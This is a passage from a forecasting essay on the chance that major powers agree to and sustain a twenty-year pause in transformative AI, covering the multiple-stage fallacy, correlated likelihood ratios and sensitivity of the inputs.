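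Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and describes three ways to commit it. The first is to estimate later stages without considering what success at the earlier ones would imply. For example, a candidate who has won four stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start. The second is to overlook other routes to the same result. The third is to give every stage a moderate probability, which makes any outcome look unlikely if enough stages are added.

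The first mistake is the most serious for a deliberation pause. Suppose the future has a 20% chance of being cooperative and an 80% chance of being rivalrous. In a cooperative world, the main powers want to wait 55% of the time, agree 70% of the time and keep the pause 80% of the time. In a rivalrous world, the figures are 5%, 20% and 30%. The averages across both worlds are 15%, 30% and 40%, which match the central inputs, and multiplying them gives 1.8%. But almost all pauses happen in the cooperative world, and multiplying within each world before adding gives the true chance of 0.2 × 0.55 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 6.4%.

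The averages gave the wrong answer because they weren't conditional. If the main powers want to wait, the world is probably a cooperative one, so the chance that they agree rises from 30% to 57%. If they also agree, the chance that the pause lasts rises from 40% to 75%. Anyone who uses 30% for agreement should therefore imagine leaders who already want to wait, and ask what must have happened to make them want to, because picturing today's governments will make the estimate too low.

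Splitting one step into several is the easier mistake to catch. A forecaster could divide agreement into four steps: opening talks, choosing what to forbid, settling on inspections and ratifying the treaty. Giving each step 60% sounds generous but puts agreement as a whole at only 13%. To keep the original 30%, each step would need about 74%.

Yudkowsky advises people not to use the method at all. One of his bad examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether doctors will ever revive frozen bodies. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman, blogging as jefftk (2016), replies that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones and could see only one likely route. He admits that his first version had so many categories for other problems that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failure. He still recommends the method because it makes people think through the steps. He says it works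 fairly well for businesses, which often use it to estimate how many website visitors will buy something.

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe, and later raised his estimate. He notes that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things must happen for its conclusion to hold, and that some events do require many conditions. He calls his product a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises, and he would add a percentage point or two to account for this. His low and high inputs gave a range of about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

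His checks are worth copying. He restated his argument with fewer premises, and he also reversed it so that the premises described things going well. For a pause, a forecaster could directly estimate the chance that one starts and the chance that it then lasts. If the Metaculus 5% is right about the start, a 40% chance of lasting gives 2%, close to the chain's 1.8%. She could also ask whether she really believes there is an 85% chance that leaders won't want to wait, and change that input if it sounds too confident.

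Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to check the chain, but the chain is still worth using because a twenty-year pause requires every condition in it and there are only four. If the method has distorted the central inputs, they are more likely to be too low than too high.

### When one power imposes the pause

The full question excludes a freeze imposed by one dominant power, but a forecaster interested in any twenty-year freeze has to include it.

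Suppose there is a 25% chance that one power dominates if people still steer events, and a 10% chance that it chooses to wait. Using the earlier estimate of a 36% chance that the pause lasts, this route contributes 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.36, or 0.54%. It adds this much, even though such a ruler would rarely want to wait, because it doesn't require an agreement.

An agreement among several powers is possible only in the 75% of cases where nobody dominates, so the 1.08% for an agreed pause shrinks to 0.81%. With this adjustment, adding the 0.54% gives a total of 1.35% instead of 1.62%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the general danger of overestimating the total by adding up many routes, which is the long-chain mistake in reverse. People hesitate to give a far-fetched route 0.01%, just as they hesitate to give a step 95%. Ten such routes at 1% each would push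 the chance of a freeze above 10%, and most of that would come from routes that nobody had thought about for long.

### Updating on related signs

Suppose that in 2032 the United States and China sign a treaty limiting AI, create a shared register of AI chips, and fund a body to study the long-term future. The rough likelihood ratios for these signs were 2, 3 and 4. Their product, 24, would raise the central forecast for the full question from 1.8% to 31%, but that is too high because the signs are related.

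In 1999, a similar mistake helped to convict Sally Clark, an innocent English solicitor, of murdering two of her babies. A paediatrician took the chance of one crib death in a family like hers, about 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* explains that this works only if a first death doesn't change the chance of a second, and babies in one family share genes and a home. An appeal court overturned her convictions in 2003.

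The treaty and the register are related because inspectors would need the register to enforce the treaty. Suppose the treaty appears in 80% of futures with a pause and 40% of the others, and the register in 60% and 20%. If governments create a register only where there is a treaty, both signs appear together in 60% of futures with a pause and 20% of the others, so the ratio for the pair is 3. The treaty alone raises the forecast from 1.8% to 3.5%, and adding the register raises it to 5.2%. Treating the signs as independent would have given a ratio of 6 and a forecast of 9.9%.

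The body on the long-term future is less closely related to the other signs, since a safety treaty doesn't require such a body. But two governments that get on well enough to sign a treaty are also more likely to fund a joint committee. If we cut the body's ratio from 4 to 3 to allow for this, the three signs have a combined ratio of 9 and the forecast reaches 14%, less than half of the 31%. When nobody knows how signs are related, a cautious forecaster can group those that probably share a cause and count only the strongest in each group.

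The forecaster can check this result by going back to the chain. A treaty might raise the chance of agreement from 0.3 to 0.45 and the chance of lasting from 0.4 to 0.5, while leaving the chance of a wish to wait at 0.15. The product is 3.4%, almost the same as the 3.5% from the likelihood ratio. If the two methods had given very different answers, either the ratio or the new inputs would be wrong.

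None of the favourable signs had appeared by early December 2026. That shouldn't lower the forecast much, because most of them would appear years later even if a pause were going to happen. The central inputs also already reflect current politics, so a forecaster who lowered them again for that reason would be counting the same evidence twice.

### Which input matters most, and when to revise it

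Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the answer, so the input people are least sure about matters most. The table changes one input at a time to its sceptical or favourable value and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Result with the sceptical value | Result with the favourable value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still steer events | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2 |
| The main powers want to wait | 0.4% | 2.9% | 8 |
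| They agree | 0.4% | 1.8% | 5 |
| The pause lasts twenty years | 0.5% | 1.6% | 3 |

The forecast depends most on whether the main powers want to wait. This is also the input with the least historical evidence, because past restraints show how long agreements last but rarely what leaders would do when they could gain this much. More research on verification would help estimate the last two inputs, but it would do little to improve the forecast if the forecaster has no idea whether anybody will want a pause.

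A forecaster may also be unsure which set of inputs to believe. With a 50% weight on the central set, 20% on the favourable and 30% on the sceptical, the probability for the full question is 0.5 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 12% + 0.3 × 0.1%, or about 3.3%. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from the favourable set, so the weight on that set matters more than adjustments to the central numbers. If its weight falls to 10% and the sceptical set takes the difference, the answer drops to 2.1%.

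Until transformative AI arrives, revising the forecast once a year is probably enough, with an extra revision whenever a sign meets its threshold. Reacting to every headline risks counting the same evidence more than once. If a forecaster treats ten speeches about slowing AI as separate signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, the forecast rises from 1.8% to 20%, even though all ten speeches may be responses to the same accident.

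After the arrival date, the forecast is worth revising every month, because the five-year deadline is getting closer and the forecast should fall even when nothing happens. If the 4.5% chance of a start is spread evenly over the five years, then after four years without a pause, the chance that one will start in time is less than 1%. The chance that it starts in time and lasts twenty years is then about 0.4%.
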